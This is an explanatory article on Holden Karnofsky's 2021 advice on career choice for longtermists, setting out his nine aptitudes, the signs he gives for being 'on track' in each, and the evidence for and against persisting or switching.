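# Karnofsky's signs of being "on track" in an aptitude for longtermist careers

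## What Karnofsky means by an aptitude, and why he looks for signs of progress

In June 2021 Holden Karnofsky published "My current impressions on career choice for longtermists" on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good with one's money and working life. He described nine kinds of ability that someone might build early in a career. For each, he suggested ways to try it out and, under the heading "On track?", results that people could use to judge their progress.

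By then, Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. That same month, in *Open Philanthropy’s New Co-CEO*, he described himself as increasingly focused on the very long-run future. He joined the AI company Anthropic in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). He works there on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. He was still writing about that policy in February 2026, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Open Philanthropy announced in November 2025 that it had changed its name to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

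### The terms

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. People who hold this view often start choosing a career by picking a cause, a problem to work on such as AI safety or pandemic prevention. Or they start with a path, a plan to reach a specific role, often in a given cause or organization. Karnofsky associated paths with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact. Its largest funder was Open Philanthropy.

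Karnofsky uses "aptitude" to mean a cluster of skills that a person can build in many jobs and causes and carry from one to another. For example, someone who learns to manage people at a software company keeps that skill after moving to an AI lab.

The line between an aptitude and a path is blurry, and Rob Wiblin pressed Karnofsky on it in the August 2021 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*. Someone who takes a project management job to build an aptitude looks a lot like someone in the first year of a project management career. Karnofsky agreed, but answered that a path is defined by a specific endpoint, such as a kind of organization, a problem or a role. He thought the distinction disappeared in careers with well-marked stages, where people have to start early and get plenty of help judging their progress.

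Karnofsky was already discussing personal fit in January 2014, in an interview published by 80,000 Hours as *Holden Karnofsky on the importance of personal fit*. He defined it as a person's chances of ultimately excelling in a role if they work hard at it, which he distinguished from performing well right now. He had in mind something closer to a line of work in which a person could realistically become a star if they were very persistent and didn't burn out.

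Career capital is anything that puts a person in a better position to have impact later, such as skills, connections, credentials or savings. Karnofsky told Wiblin that an aptitude is one kind of career capital. Not all career capital is an aptitude, since a famous former employer or a year's salary in the bank also counts, and neither is something a person is good at.

### The nine aptitudes

Karnofsky's list runs as follows.

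- Organization building, running and boosting: bringing generally useful skills to an organization, among them management, operations, recruiting, fundraising, accounting and corporate law.
- Political and bureaucratic: rising to an influential position in a government, or in an institution such as the World Bank, and giving long-run goals more weight there.
- Conceptual and empirical research on core longtermist topics: reaching correct answers to questions that affect what people should do, such as which causes matter most or how likely a given catastrophe is.
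- Communicator: getting well-grounded ideas across to a particular audience, which could be the general public or a few dozen policymakers.
- Entrepreneur: founding an organization and building it until it can run well without its founder.
- Community building: bringing together people with shared interests and goals, through introductions, events and recruiting, so that they become more committed and better able to act.
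- Software engineering: writing software at AI labs, or at other organizations that do heavy analysis. Karnofsky also mentions the pay, which matters to would-be donors.
- Information security: keeping information safe from people who have no authority to read or alter it.
- Academia: the usual route through a Ph.D. and publications toward a tenured post.

Karnofsky says there isn't much difference between the aptitude and a path for information security and academia. Both names already describe a fairly definite career, whereas "organization building" covers both an office manager and a chief executive. So "I'm on track in this aptitude" is a much more specific statement about an academic than about someone in operations.

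Karnofsky expected his list of nine aptitudes to have gaps. When a commenter proposed adding negotiation, the skill of settling conflicts of interest, he replied that he had mostly looked for things people can try early, stick with if they go well, and fairly reliably build a career around, even if that career never includes direct work, meaning a job aimed at a priority problem itself. Negotiation seemed to him more like something people develop later, as they rise through an organization or a government. Because he chose the nine aptitudes partly for being testable early, we should expect them to be, and this is little evidence about whether other important abilities are too.

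People can also combine aptitudes. A reasonably strong engineer who is also a reasonably strong manager can run an engineering team, and may contribute more that way than in either role alone. Karnofsky advises starting with one aptitude and adding another when an opening appears, because specialization is powerful and few people do well by building several at once at the start.

### The case for choosing by aptitude

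Karnofsky's argument starts from the shortage of jobs aimed directly at longtermist goals in 2021. Whether one was open on someone's preferred path when they went looking was largely luck. Suppose twenty people who could all do a job well apply for a single opening. The nineteen who are rejected learn almost nothing from it about whether they could do the work or what to try next.

An aptitude has a lower barrier to entry. A person who wonders whether they could be a good project manager can almost certainly find some job managing projects, if not at an AI safety organization then at an accounting software firm. Karnofsky claims in the 80,000 Hours interview that success in a job is evidence that a person fits the aptitude, and failure is evidence that they don't. Neither is much evidence about the cause or the path. He also thinks other people can supply evidence, including colleagues who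 have never heard of longtermism and would find it odd, because they can still tell whether someone runs a project well.

He also believes that this evidence keeps its value for longer. He thinks most people's best guess about where they will be working in ten years is wrong, and that a good first year on a twenty-year plan is poor evidence about year fifteen. But a project manager who keeps getting raises and praise will probably keep getting better at the job. When Wiblin asked why aptitudes should be easier to read than paths, Karnofsky said he was "not really sure why I think that". He had imagined choosing by cause or by path when he was young, and noticed that he would have had trouble learning from one year to the next what to do differently. He had watched a lot of careers, but he offered only this introspection and no data. It is plausible that a job gives more feedback about a skill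 than about a distant plan, but this doesn't establish how well good early feedback predicts later excellence.

Karnofsky thinks the choice of cause or path usually doesn't determine most of the good a person does, which makes feedback about skill more useful. In the post, he guesses that differences in impact within an aptitude are probably much larger than the differences between aptitudes, so that an outstanding communicator does far more good than someone barely hanging on to a job in a supposedly higher-impact field. He told Wiblin that in the job market, people who are incredible at something are much more in demand than people who are great at it, who are in turn much more in demand than people who are good at it. He was more cautious there about causes and paths, saying that the predictable difference between them usually doesn't outweigh the difference in how good a person will be,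 "or usually at least they're quite competitive."

From this he draws a rule of thumb, which is to minimize *N*, the number of people who are more in demand for an aptitude than you are. More informally, he advises people to do what they'll succeed at. A recent graduate can't observe *N*, but the signs of being on track are a rough substitute, since a promotion or a warm reference gives some idea of where a person stands among others who do similar work.

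Karnofsky was bothered by people a year out of college who asked where they could do the most good that year. He thinks the impact of someone's first years is usually negligible compared with what they can do once they are really good at something, and that the healthiest attitude in an early job is to be there to learn. His own first job was at an investment firm that made predictions about macroeconomic events. He wanted to be able to make such predictions, though he didn't know why, and he later used what he had learned to start an organization that answers messy, poorly defined research questions.

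Someone could spend ten years building an aptitude and never get to use it in direct work. Karnofsky addresses this worry in what he calls the "aptitude-agnostic" part of his view. A successful person in an unrelated job can still donate, interest friends and colleagues in longtermist ideas, improve the community's events by attending and raising useful complaints, and stay ready to switch if an opportunity appears. He considers staying ready to switch hard, since switching may mean a large pay cut and a loss of status, and correspondingly valuable. His framework needs something like this, because if a well-developed skill were worth nothing outside direct work, the shortage of jobs would be as much of a problem for someone choosing by aptitude as for someone choosing by path, just a decade later. He also says explicitly that thinking in aptitudes won't make it easier to get the jobs people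 want, though it may help them start learning sooner what kind of work suits them.

### Two project managers

To illustrate the difference, Karnofsky asked Wiblin's listeners to imagine two people doing the same job. One hopes to learn skills that will lead to project management at an effective altruist organization. The other has no such plan, and is trying to get better at project management and find out whether they are any good at it. Twenty years later, the effective altruist organizations have all the project managers they need, but there is a job nobody foresaw at an AI lab outside the movement, where a capable manager can gain a voice in some of the key decisions.

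The person with the plan has spent those years asking "Is my plan working?", while the other has asked what Karnofsky considers the right question: "Am I good at this, or should I switch to another aptitude?" The two could have received identical performance reviews. A good review shows that someone is good at the work, but it is little evidence that the plan will succeed, because that depends on what some other organization will want to hire for in two decades. The difference becomes clear after a bad review, which gives the person asking about skill a reason to consider other work, while the planner may well put up with it as necessary for getting where they want to go.

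The story is a little too convenient as an argument, because Karnofsky decides how it ends. The planner would have done fine if the effective altruist organizations had needed project managers after all. The planner was also building the same skill the whole time, and so could presumably apply for the job at the AI lab too. The story separates the two questions well, but it doesn't show that people who plan toward an endpoint do worse on average.

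Karnofsky takes the same approach with people who call him for advice. A caller starts with what they want to be in ten years, and he asks which jobs they are considering now, what they have been good at and enjoyed, and what each job would involve day to day. He says he often ends up giving people permission to do what they already wanted to do.

### The same idea in 2014

Karnofsky had made most of this argument seven years earlier, in a January 2014 interview with 80,000 Hours. He argued that fit should be a top priority early in a career because it is easier to judge than impact, and because people find it harder to change roles than causes. His example was a tobacco salesperson, who can become great at selling and then move to a charity as a fundraiser whenever they like. Becoming great at some other skill would take far longer. Waiting also lets the salesperson choose a cause based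 on what people know by then about which causes matter.

In *Conference Call on Altruistic Career Choice*, also from that year, Karnofsky (2014) contrasted career choice with GiveWell's usual work by pointing out that dollars are relatively fungible. He developed this point in the August interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on cause selection* (2014). A funder has reason to avoid a crowded field such as climate change, but an unusually talented person might still advance it greatly, and Karnofsky held that personal fit may often outweigh a cause's general effectiveness.

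Karnofsky's January interviewer had tried three options, seemed able to get good at all of them, and found it hard to learn any more about which suited him best. He also worried that aiming for fit would keep people doing what they had already done, since that is what they know they are good at. Karnofsky basically agreed that exploration and learning should count alongside fit. Asked how to help people find out about their fit, he suggested talking to someone who holds the job before taking it, and being more willing to leave and try something else. He didn't say how a person would know when to leave, a question he tried to address in the "On track?" passages of 2021.

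### How much weight he wanted the post to carry

Karnofsky said he had put much less time into career choice than 80,000 Hours had. He offered aptitudes as one framework among several and thought people should consult more than one, because any single framework can be too dogmatic for an individual case. He also discouraged readers from "taking advice", by which he meant making a radically different decision because of what they think a particular person would want them to do. Career choice is personal, he wrote, and an adviser can easily miss something important about someone's personality or situation, especially when writing for strangers on the internet. A reader who quits a job only because it fails one of his milestones would be using the post in the way he warned against.

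Another reader asked why the post addressed only longtermists. The reader wrote that the first five aptitudes seemed just as relevant to anyone trying to do good, and that the narrower framing felt unwelcoming, as though people with other priorities weren't worth considering. Karnofsky replied that he had been thinking most about longtermism and believed career choice was probably trickiest and most frustrating there. He suspected that much of the advice applied more widely but wasn't sure enough to claim it, and a list for all of effective altruism would have been harder to write without noticeable omissions. He regretted that the framing had felt unwelcoming and added a link to his explanation near the top of the post.

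## The signs for each aptitude

*My current impressions on career choice for longtermists* gives six sets of signs for its nine aptitudes, in mostly short passages headed "On track?". Karnofsky wrote no separate signs for software engineering or information security, and referred readers to those for organization building. For academia, he said his answer was essentially the same as for politics.

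Karnofsky's signs differ most in who judges whether a person is on track, though he doesn't sort them that way. A manager gets performance reviews as a routine part of the job, while someone researching on their own has to decide what would count as a good year.

| Aptitude | Signs of being on track | Main judge | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization building | Raises, promotions, good reviews; glowing references from impressive close colleagues | Employer and colleagues | None given |
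| Software engineering | As for organization building | Employer and colleagues | None given |
| Information security | As for organization building | Employer and colleagues | None given |
| Political and bureaucratic | Fast, impressive advancement by the institution's standards; honest input from experienced insiders; work that feels sustainable | Institution | None given |
| Academia | As for political and bureaucratic | Academic field | None given |
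| Communicator | Success on a communications career track, or a following | Profession or audience | 2–3 years |
| Research | Steady work and output; several new, important points; agreement from respected people; useful connections | The researcher, then others in the field | 1 year full-time, or 2–3 years at one day a week |
| Entrepreneur | Reasonable finances, no clear disasters, success in attracting talent | The founder | First couple of years |
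| Community building | Double-digit regular attendance and a handful of highly promising people, or events that people return to and recommend | The organizer and those who attend | 1–3 years for a regular group |

### Employers and colleagues

For organization building, Karnofsky's rough test is how well someone performs in general. Raises, promotions and performance reviews are evidence of this. He thinks one of the best indicators is that a person's closest colleagues are enthusiastic about them and would give them a glowing reference, provided those colleagues and the organization are impressive.

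That proviso makes the sign more informative but harder to use. A beginner may not know what an impressive operations team looks like. Strong colleagues also make it harder to stand out, and Karnofsky tells software engineers that the more talented their peers are, the better. Slow promotion at a demanding company could therefore be a better sign than quick promotion at a less demanding one.

A commenter thought the post put a lot of weight on conventional success. Karnofsky replied that he hadn't meant that people should collect the most impressive credentials they can. Raises, promotions and good working relationships are conventional things to want, but outsiders can't always see or interpret them. He said he was skeptical of advanced degrees unless someone was highly confident that they wanted a career that requires one.

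Karnofsky's advice on getting started in software engineering includes one more yardstick. He suggested beginning with an intensive coding course such as App Academy or Lambda School, and guessed in 2021 that a person would need to be in the top few percent of the course to get a role at an AI lab like DeepMind or OpenAI. He gave no comparable yardstick for information security. He guessed that the best jobs for learning it were at large technology companies, especially Google, but he knew of few effective altruists with advanced careers in the field.

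Someone can show all these signs and still feel that they aren't contributing to a great mission. Karnofsky thinks that early in an organization-building career, performing well matters more than working somewhere with an exciting mission, as long as the work is reasonably enjoyable and sustainable.

He had explained why in an interview that 80,000 Hours published anonymously in *Anonymous contributors answer* (2019), and that he later acknowledged as his. He thought it was probably better to be world-class at a job that might not matter much in itself than to be an "okay" AI safety researcher. The people he saw getting incredible opportunities in AI had reached the top of something, so the labs and the government wanted their help. They also had friends and connections that no one else had. But his examples are all people who succeeded, so they are little evidence of what happens to those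 who aim for the top of an unimportant field and end up merely good at it.

He also thought people underestimate how hard it is to become that good. A college student can get an A by working unsustainably hard for a short time. To become world-class, he estimated, someone might need to work 30 to 80 good hours a week, 45 to 50 weeks a year, for at least five years and often ten to twenty. That is a total of 6,750 to 80,000 hours. Hardly anyone could keep that up in work they dislike, which is why he put so much weight on excitement and fit. A first annual review therefore comes at most a fifth of the way through.

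The mission should count for more once a person has a stable sense of what they are good at and isn't growing rapidly. Karnofsky told Wiblin that when someone says they are very good at their work, happy to keep doing it and no longer improving dramatically, he switches frameworks and tells them to find a way to work on AI.

### Institutions, professions and audiences

In government, a person is on track if their career is advancing quickly and impressively by the institution's own standards. Newcomers can't easily tell what counts as quick, so they need guidance from more experienced people there. Karnofsky counts having good enough relationships with such people to get honest input as a further sign of being on track. He also suggests that anyone thinking of joining first ask people late in their careers how long it takes to reach the kind of position they are hoping for. A newcomer could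 later measure their own progress against the answers.

The post sets no time limit here, but in the podcast interview Karnofsky said that after about a year, peers or close connections could probably tell someone whether they were moving up at a good rate or stalling, and what people didn't like about them.

Advancement within an institution doesn't have to be in an area that matters to longtermists. Karnofsky thinks someone who is doing well has reasonably good odds of eventually moving to a relevant part of the institution. He is warier of graduate school, where a person can spend a long time without learning much about the career. If he is right, good grades in law school are weak evidence that someone would do well in a government ministry.

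For political careers, Karnofsky gives special weight to whether the work feels sustainable, because advancement depends heavily on how long people stay and how consistently they meet the institution's expectations, including unstated ones. While insiders can report on a person's promotions, only that person knows whether they could tolerate another fifteen years of the work.

Academics use the same signs, and can read them more easily because the steps are well defined and there are plenty of people to ask. Karnofsky encourages them to put a lot of weight on succeeding by traditional standards when they choose a field and topics, and not to try too hard to produce work relevant to longtermism early on. A well-regarded paper on an unrelated subject would presumably count for more than an ignored one on existential risk. The signs can mislead in AI, where impressive early work can lead to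 a scientist role at a private lab even before someone finishes a Ph.D. A student who leaves academia for that job may be doing very well despite no longer meeting the academic signs.

For communicators, Karnofsky asks how successful someone is by the standards of their own track, such as journalism or public relations. Building a following through independent work, like a blog or podcast, is also a clear sign of promise. He thinks people can get a pretty good sense of how they are doing on either measure within two to three years. They don't need to have written about longtermism in that time, because the skill they are building is communicating with a particular audience. He advises choosing that audience first, by asking what type of person one understands better than most longtermists do. A following is weaker evidence if it isn't the intended audience. For example, a blogger who set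 out to reach policymakers but attracted fifty thousand teenagers has little evidence that they can reach policymakers.

### Founders and organizers

Karnofsky thinks a founder is doing reasonably well in the first couple of years if the finances are in decent shape, nothing has clearly gone badly wrong and talented people have been willing to join. After that, he considers it a big judgment call. The aptitude also includes building an organization that can run well without its founder, and he says it can take several years, sometimes more than ten, before a founder can responsibly leave.

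The three signs also leave out whether the organization's work is any good. Karnofsky and his GiveWell co-founder, Elie Hassenfeld, meant to publish recommendations for five causes by Thanksgiving 2007. As Karnofsky recalls in *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*, they published one on December 6, another soon after, and the rest in about May. In *The Wicked Problem Experience*, he calls the result "actually pretty bad". A few years later, when GiveWell began to move serious money, it had none of the same top charities and used very little of the same method. GiveWell could still have counted as on track by the three signs despite its late, weak first product, which seems right in hindsight. But an organization that never improved could have counted as on track too.

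Karnofsky found it harder to say what being on track means in community building. In his example of a group that holds meetups, an organizer is doing well if, within one to three years, they have played a major part in bringing together people who interact regularly. A good number of these people should be highly engaged, and some should seem likely to spend much of their careers on longtermist work and succeed at it. He had in mind roughly double-digit regular attendance and "a handful of highly promising people", though he warned that communities vary a lot.

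Organizers can easily count attendance, but they can only predict whether a twenty-year-old who comes every week will have a successful longtermist career, and they have strong reasons to hope so.

Other organizers run events that help people make new connections. They can look at who attends, especially who comes back, and who recommends the events to others. More generally, Karnofsky asks whether a good number of people value and recommend the organizer's space or service, whether the organizer has a strong sense of whom it is for and what they get from it, and whether some especially promising people use it heavily.

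### Research and its clock

Karnofsky discusses research at greater length because he knows it well. He also considered it one of the hardest aptitudes to succeed at in 2021, since it demands so much self-direction. He offers four milestones:

- The person is successfully devoting time to the work and producing content.
- In their own judgment, they have made and explained multiple points about crucial longtermist topics that are novel, valid and of some real importance, though not necessarily earth-shattering.
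- They have had enough feedback, through upvotes, comments or personal messages, to feel that at least several other people agree. These should be people whose judgment they respect and who have thought seriously about the topics.
- They are making meaningful connections with others interested in the topics, of a kind that seems likely to lead to more funding or job opportunities.

Karnofsky expects many people to find the first sign the hardest. Under an unusual exception to the fourth sign, a researcher can still be on track when the leading organizations on a topic seem uninterested or defensive, as long as other people notice this and offer help.

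Someone doing this work can find it very hard to judge their own progress. Karnofsky gives an example from GiveWell in 2007, reconstructed from memory. He wanted to claim that the charities that had ignored GiveWell's emails had no good evidence of impact on their websites. He had 48 charities to check, got through six in the first hour, and expected to finish in eight hours. Two weeks later, after a long detour through papers about wells and iron supplements, he was only a third of the way down the list. He had no mentors or peer reviewers to tell him to stop, and no recognized standard for how much checking was enough.

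Karnofsky's "very rough impression/guess" is that someone who is an excellent fit should be able to mostly reach the four milestones in a year of full-time independent work, or in two to three years at 20% time, such as one day a week.

At 250 working days a year, a full-time researcher has 250 days in one year, while someone who works one day a week has 100 to 150 days over two to three years. Karnofsky treats those 100 to 150 days as enough to do what takes 250 full-time days, which makes each part-time day worth between 1.7 and 2.5 full-time ones.

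His reason is that this kind of work involves a lot of "background processing" of ideas. Someone who works on a question only on Fridays can still have it in mind all week, and for two or three years instead of one.

Lost focus might explain some of the difference too. In a footnote, Karnofsky says his time limits already allow for the difficulty of putting many hours into this work, and that even people who are a great fit will frequently struggle to focus and do less than they intended. He later wrote that early in such a project it is often unrealistic to expect more than a few hours of solid work a day. If a full-time researcher manages three hours a day, and someone fresh from a week of other work manages six each Friday, the full-time year gives 750 hours and the two to three years of Fridays give 600 to 900, which is about equal. But Karnofsky doesn't claim that part-time researchers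 focus better, and he gives no data for how he converts full-time work to part-time.

Karnofsky starts counting when someone is setting aside time for the work and intends to try it. He wouldn't wait until they are successfully spending time on it, because actually doing the work is one of the most challenging parts. Someone who reserves a year for research and avoids the work for most of it has therefore used the whole year.

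A commenter asked whether the goal after that year was just to get better at similar work, since Scott Alexander, the Slate Star Codex blogger, seemed to be doing about the same thing as eight years earlier. Karnofsky answered that a year is probably enough to see "signs of life", but that fulfilling one's potential could take much longer. He expected many researchers to get steadily better at tackling vaguer, more open-ended questions, which would let them work on more important ones. They would also become faster, more thorough and better at explaining their findings, and some would learn to hire and train others.

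Karnofsky expected some people to have their best insights early and then find it harder to innovate as their field developed. He guessed that people who answer questions improve more steadily than people who come up with new ones. Someone with wholly original ideas might therefore reach the milestones quickly but improve less afterward than a slower colleague.

### A year of Fridays

Suppose Ruth, an actuary who works four days a week, decides one January to spend her Fridays on research. She picks one of Karnofsky's example questions, the odds this century of a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and cools the Earth. Her progress is measured from that January, even though she writes nothing on seven of the first twelve Fridays.

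The question also keeps growing, as Karnofsky warns such questions do. Ruth needs to know the odds of a nuclear war, then how much soot each weapon would put into the air, then whether anyone might use bigger weapons. In April she gives up on the whole question and studies only the soot, which Karnofsky says could make the work more tractable.

By December she has published three posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. One summarizes existing estimates. Another argues that two well-known estimates share a doubtful assumption about how cities burn, which she believes nobody has pointed out before. The last explains that argument to a wider audience. She gets forty upvotes, and a climate scientist whose work she admires writes to say she is right. Another specialist comments that she has misread one of the papers. The climate scientist asks her to look over a draft, but nobody mentions a job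 or a grant.

Ruth has met the first milestone, though in March she would have seemed to be missing it. She hasn't yet met the second, because Karnofsky asks for several new points and she has made at most one. The third is unclear. Upvotes count as feedback, but she can't tell what the forty voters know about soot, and the two experts she has heard from disagree. The fourth is also unclear, since commenting on a draft may not lead to anything.

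She has used 50 of her 100 to 150 days, so she isn't late. If she had quit her job in January and produced the same three posts, she would have used up her full-time year and reached only one of the four milestones. Karnofsky's guess would then suggest that she isn't an excellent fit. She might still be a fairly good one, but he gives no timetable for judging that.

### When the signs are bad or mixed

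Karnofsky describes people who are doing well in much more detail than people who aren't. He doesn't say how many years without a promotion should worry a civil servant, or whether a researcher who runs out of time should stop or take another six months. He went slightly further with Wiblin, saying that someone stalling in government might start to think about trying something else.

The post has no rule for judging mixed results. For example, a founder may have plenty of money but be unable to hire anyone good, or a civil servant may be rising fast but miserable. The milestones are most explicit for research, but even there Karnofsky says that excellent people should "mostly" reach them, without saying whether three out of four is enough or whether some matter more than others.

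He filled part of this gap for research in 2022, in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, which deals with very hard questions, mainly about AI. There he set out a series of steps and said when it would be reasonable to stop:

1. Imagine having the basic background and a free day to work on the question. Stop if the whole thing feels bizarre and impossible to picture.
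2. Read enough to get started. Stop if the reading is aversive, if several attempts at the key texts lead nowhere, or if it keeps expanding without bringing the work any closer.
3. Free up a day. Stop if it doesn't produce at least two hours of solid, focused work and some progress, and another couple of tries go the same way.
4. Free up four weeks. Stop if they don't produce about 60 hours of such work, or three hours per working day, along with a growing sense of being able to do it.
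5. Spend several months on the question, aiming for a rough draft that argues for at least one useful point.

He turns to feedback from others as evidence only after that. He expected most people to stop within the first three steps, none of which requires leaving a job.

If three of Ruth's blank Fridays had come in a row in January, she could reasonably have stopped before the end of the month, with almost three years left on the 2021 timeline. She would never have found her point about burning cities. Karnofsky does say that people might want to try several questions before giving up on this kind of work altogether, and Ruth did better with a narrower question.

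An unproductive day is less worrying for someone with a record of finishing similar projects, which Ruth doesn't have. Karnofsky describes clearing a whole day for a project, playing nine hours of video games and concluding that he is doing great, because the last five times he did something like this he eventually got going and finished on time.

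## Whether the signs justify persisting or switching

Karnofsky's advice implies an argument for acting on the signs, though he never sets it out in one place. It has four premises:

1. People can observe how well they are doing early on.
2. Early performance predicts whether they will eventually excel.
3. People who excel at an aptitude usually find a way to do a lot of good with it.
4. How good someone is at an aptitude matters more than which aptitude they chose.

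If all four are true, people should persist when the signs are good and try something else when they aren't.

Karnofsky gives little evidence for the first two, and was "not really sure" why he believed the first. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he called promotions, enjoyment and sustainability "actual predictors" of whether someone will end up really good. But when Wiblin asked what he had observed that supported his approach, he said it was pretty hard to have justified empirical beliefs about career choice, because so much depends on things only the person choosing knows. He had mostly looked at people doing great things and asked how they got there.

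This again starts from people who succeeded, so it can show only how many excellent people had good early signs. Someone deciding whether to persist needs to know how many people with good early signs become excellent. Finding that out would also require looking at people who started well and then leveled off.

### How much a good sign is worth

These two proportions can be very different. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people try an aptitude and 200 of them are good fits. The signs appear for 80% of the good fits and 10% of the others. Then 160 good fits and 80 other people see good signs, so someone with good signs has a 67% chance of being a good fit, up from 20%. Of the 760 people without good signs, 40 are good fits, or about 5%.

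Now suppose that some people have bad managers or dull assignments, so only half of the people who are good fits show the signs. Someone without the signs then has a 12% chance of being a good fit. The table shows this case and three others.

| Case | Good fits among those who try | Good fits who show the signs | Others who show the signs | Chance of fit with the signs | Chance of fit without them |
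|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 20% | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |
| Bad workplaces hide some talent | 20% | 50% | 10% | 56% | 12% |
| An easy sign, such as an ordinary raise | 20% | 80% | 50% | 29% | 9% |
| Rare talent | 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% | 1% |
| Rare talent, demanding sign | 5% | 80% | 2% | 68% | 1% |

An ordinary raise is weak evidence because many mediocre employees get one. A glowing reference from someone impressive is presumably harder to get, so it is stronger evidence.

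The last two rows are closest to independent research. Karnofsky's one-year guess for excellent researchers is about how many people who are good fits show the signs. In *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists*, he also writes that someone who reaches the milestones "has a good shot" at a research career, and that the success rate will generally be low. For all this to be true, people who aren't good fits must hardly ever reach the milestones. That is plausible for the milestone that requires several respected people to agree, but less so for the one that people judge for themselves, since an overconfident researcher could easily believe they had made several important new points.

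Whether to switch also depends on what else the person could do. Someone with a 5% chance of being a good fit should probably leave for an aptitude where their chance is 20%. But people tend to start with whatever they think suits them best, so the next option may be less promising than the first one was at the start. If the next option offers only a 10% chance, someone at 5% should still switch, but someone at 12% has a reason to stay.

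They could also keep the aptitude and change employers. In the bad-workplace example, 820 people don't show the signs, and 100 of them are good fits. If all 820 moved to workplaces where the signs appear at the original rates, 80 good fits and 72 others would now show them. Each person showing the signs would have a 53% chance of being a good fit, and each of the rest would have a 3% chance. This is a little optimistic, because a bad first job could do lasting damage to someone's skills or references. But if a person suspects the workplace is the problem, it seems worth trying another before giving up on the work, especially if they would have to retrain to do anything else.

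### Promotions and setbacks

Researchers have tested the second premise in other settings, though not with Karnofsky's list of signs. In *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, Benson, Li and Shue (2019) studied whether companies promote people who are good at their current job instead of people who would make better managers. They had data from 2005 to 2011 on 131 American firms and 38,843 sales workers, 1,553 of whom became managers. They judged each manager by the improvement in subordinates' sales attributable to that manager, after adjusting for differences between the subordinates and for conditions at the firm each month.

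A worker who sold twice as much as a colleague was about 15% more likely to be promoted in a given month, according to a research summary published by the World Economic Forum (2019). But among workers who became managers, those who had sold twice as much improved their subordinates' sales by 7.5% less.

This doesn't mean that good salespeople generally make bad managers. If a firm mostly promotes its top sellers, a weak seller needs some other strength to be promoted, so the weak sellers who become managers will be unusually capable. To test whether firms were lowering their standards for top sellers, Benson and colleagues looked at people who became managers only because their firm happened to be promoting a lot of people at the time. Among these too, the stronger sellers made worse managers. They estimated that the average quality of managers would have been 30% higher if firms had chosen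 them only for their expected ability to manage. The firms weren't necessarily making a mistake, since the prospect of promotion may motivate everyone else to sell more.

For someone using Karnofsky's signs, a promotion is better evidence about the job they have been doing than about the one they are about to start. His example of a project manager who keeps getting raises and improving still holds, because the work stays much the same. But his organization-building aptitude includes both recruiting and executive leadership. A recruiter who is promoted quickly has learned that they are good at recruiting, but may still know almost nothing about whether they can run a department.

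The number of colleagues a worker had shared credit with on sales did predict good management, although firms didn't consistently promote people for it. This may slightly favor asking close colleagues, as Karnofsky recommends, over relying on promotions. But sharing credit for a sale is very different from earning a glowing reference, and the researchers couldn't tell exactly why it predicted good management.

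*Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) also offers some evidence on what a bad early result means. Wang, Jones and Wang compared junior scientists whose grant proposals to the U.S. National Institutes of Health fell just below the funding cutoff with those whose proposals fell just above it. Among the scientists who persevered, those who had narrowly missed funding later outperformed those who had narrowly won it. The advantage seemed to be larger than weaker scientists giving up after a near miss could explain, and Wang, Jones and Wang concluded that the setback appeared to cause those who persevered to do better.

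A narrow miss is very weak evidence about fit, because proposals just above and just below a cutoff are about equally good. A scientist who quit over one would be reacting mostly to luck. The study can't show whether the people who left would have done well by staying, and it doesn't cover people who fell far short. Its subjects had also come far enough to lead a grant application, so they already had plenty of good signs. The study therefore offers little reassurance to a beginner who has produced nothing in a year.

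### From being good to doing good

Wiblin mainly doubted the third premise. He said jobs in fields like AI, biosecurity and international relations often go to people who already know the field and the people in it, so skills may not carry over as easily as Karnofsky assumes. Karnofsky agreed only for some aptitudes. A policy adviser on AI has to learn about AI at some point, but a good manager may not need to be an expert in anything else. Many of the best AI scientists he knew had been biologists or physicists and had caught up "frighteningly quickly."

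He added that early expertise can turn out to be useless. If he had worked in AI at 23, he said, he wouldn't have been in deep learning, the approach behind modern AI systems. His wife, Daniela, had learned to manage people at a technology company before she moved into AI, and he didn't think starting in AI would have gone nearly as well for her.

Wiblin also worried about people who could be good at something important but won't be exceptional at anything. If they pursue whatever they are best at, they might end up fairly good at something that hardly matters. Karnofsky was a little worried about this too. He hadn't built a model of it, but he thought his reasoning "scales down okay", since someone who is good at their job will have better colleagues and opportunities than someone who is just okay.

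Karnofsky limited the claim to the aptitudes on his list. For two of them picked at random, he would probably expect more impact from someone good at one than from someone okay at the other. But he thought plenty of other aptitudes were much less likely to lead to good results. He would tell a future NBA most valuable player to choose basketball over barely finishing an AI Ph.D., but would tell almost anyone else facing that choice to go into AI. He also warned against jobs that everybody wants, such as some kinds of entertainment, because employers can easily replace people. The fourth premise therefore applies to a list from which he had already removed most of the unimportant work.

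Even then, a mediocre performer should not necessarily switch. Suppose an outstanding engineer does a hundred times as much good as a mediocre one. The mediocre engineer gains from leaving only if they would be better at something else. If they would be mediocre at everything, they might as well stay, or choose the cause where mediocre people are most useful. Karnofsky's advice relies on people being much better at some kinds of work than at others. This is probably true to some extent, but he doesn't estimate how large the differences are.

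Karnofsky's examples don't help much here. When Wiblin asked who had succeeded by trying to flourish first, Karnofsky said it felt like "everyone I know." He cited Open Philanthropy's staff but conceded that many of them had joined because they thought the job would be high-impact. Wiblin said that he and many of his friends had also done well in jobs they took early on for their impact, and that they had expected to be good at those jobs. If both ways of choosing lead to the same job, success in that job isn't evidence that either way is better.

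### Regretted degrees and crash efforts

Linch Zhang, the commenter who had questioned the post's emphasis on conventional success, gave anecdotal figures on regret among longtermists Zhang knew. More than 60% of those with Ph.D.s from top schools regretted finishing them, and more than 80% of those with medical degrees regretted theirs. Zhang suggested several ways to reconcile this with the post. Many of these people worked in research, where conventional success might be a weaker sign. Karnofsky might have had a much higher standard of success in mind, or the people with regrets might be wrong.

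Zhang didn't say how many people this covered, and suspected that effective altruists outside the San Francisco Bay Area valued such degrees more. People can also regret a degree that helped them. Still, someone who completes a doctorate at a top school has usually done well throughout, and many of these people wished they had stopped. Doing well at something can make it harder to notice that another option is better.

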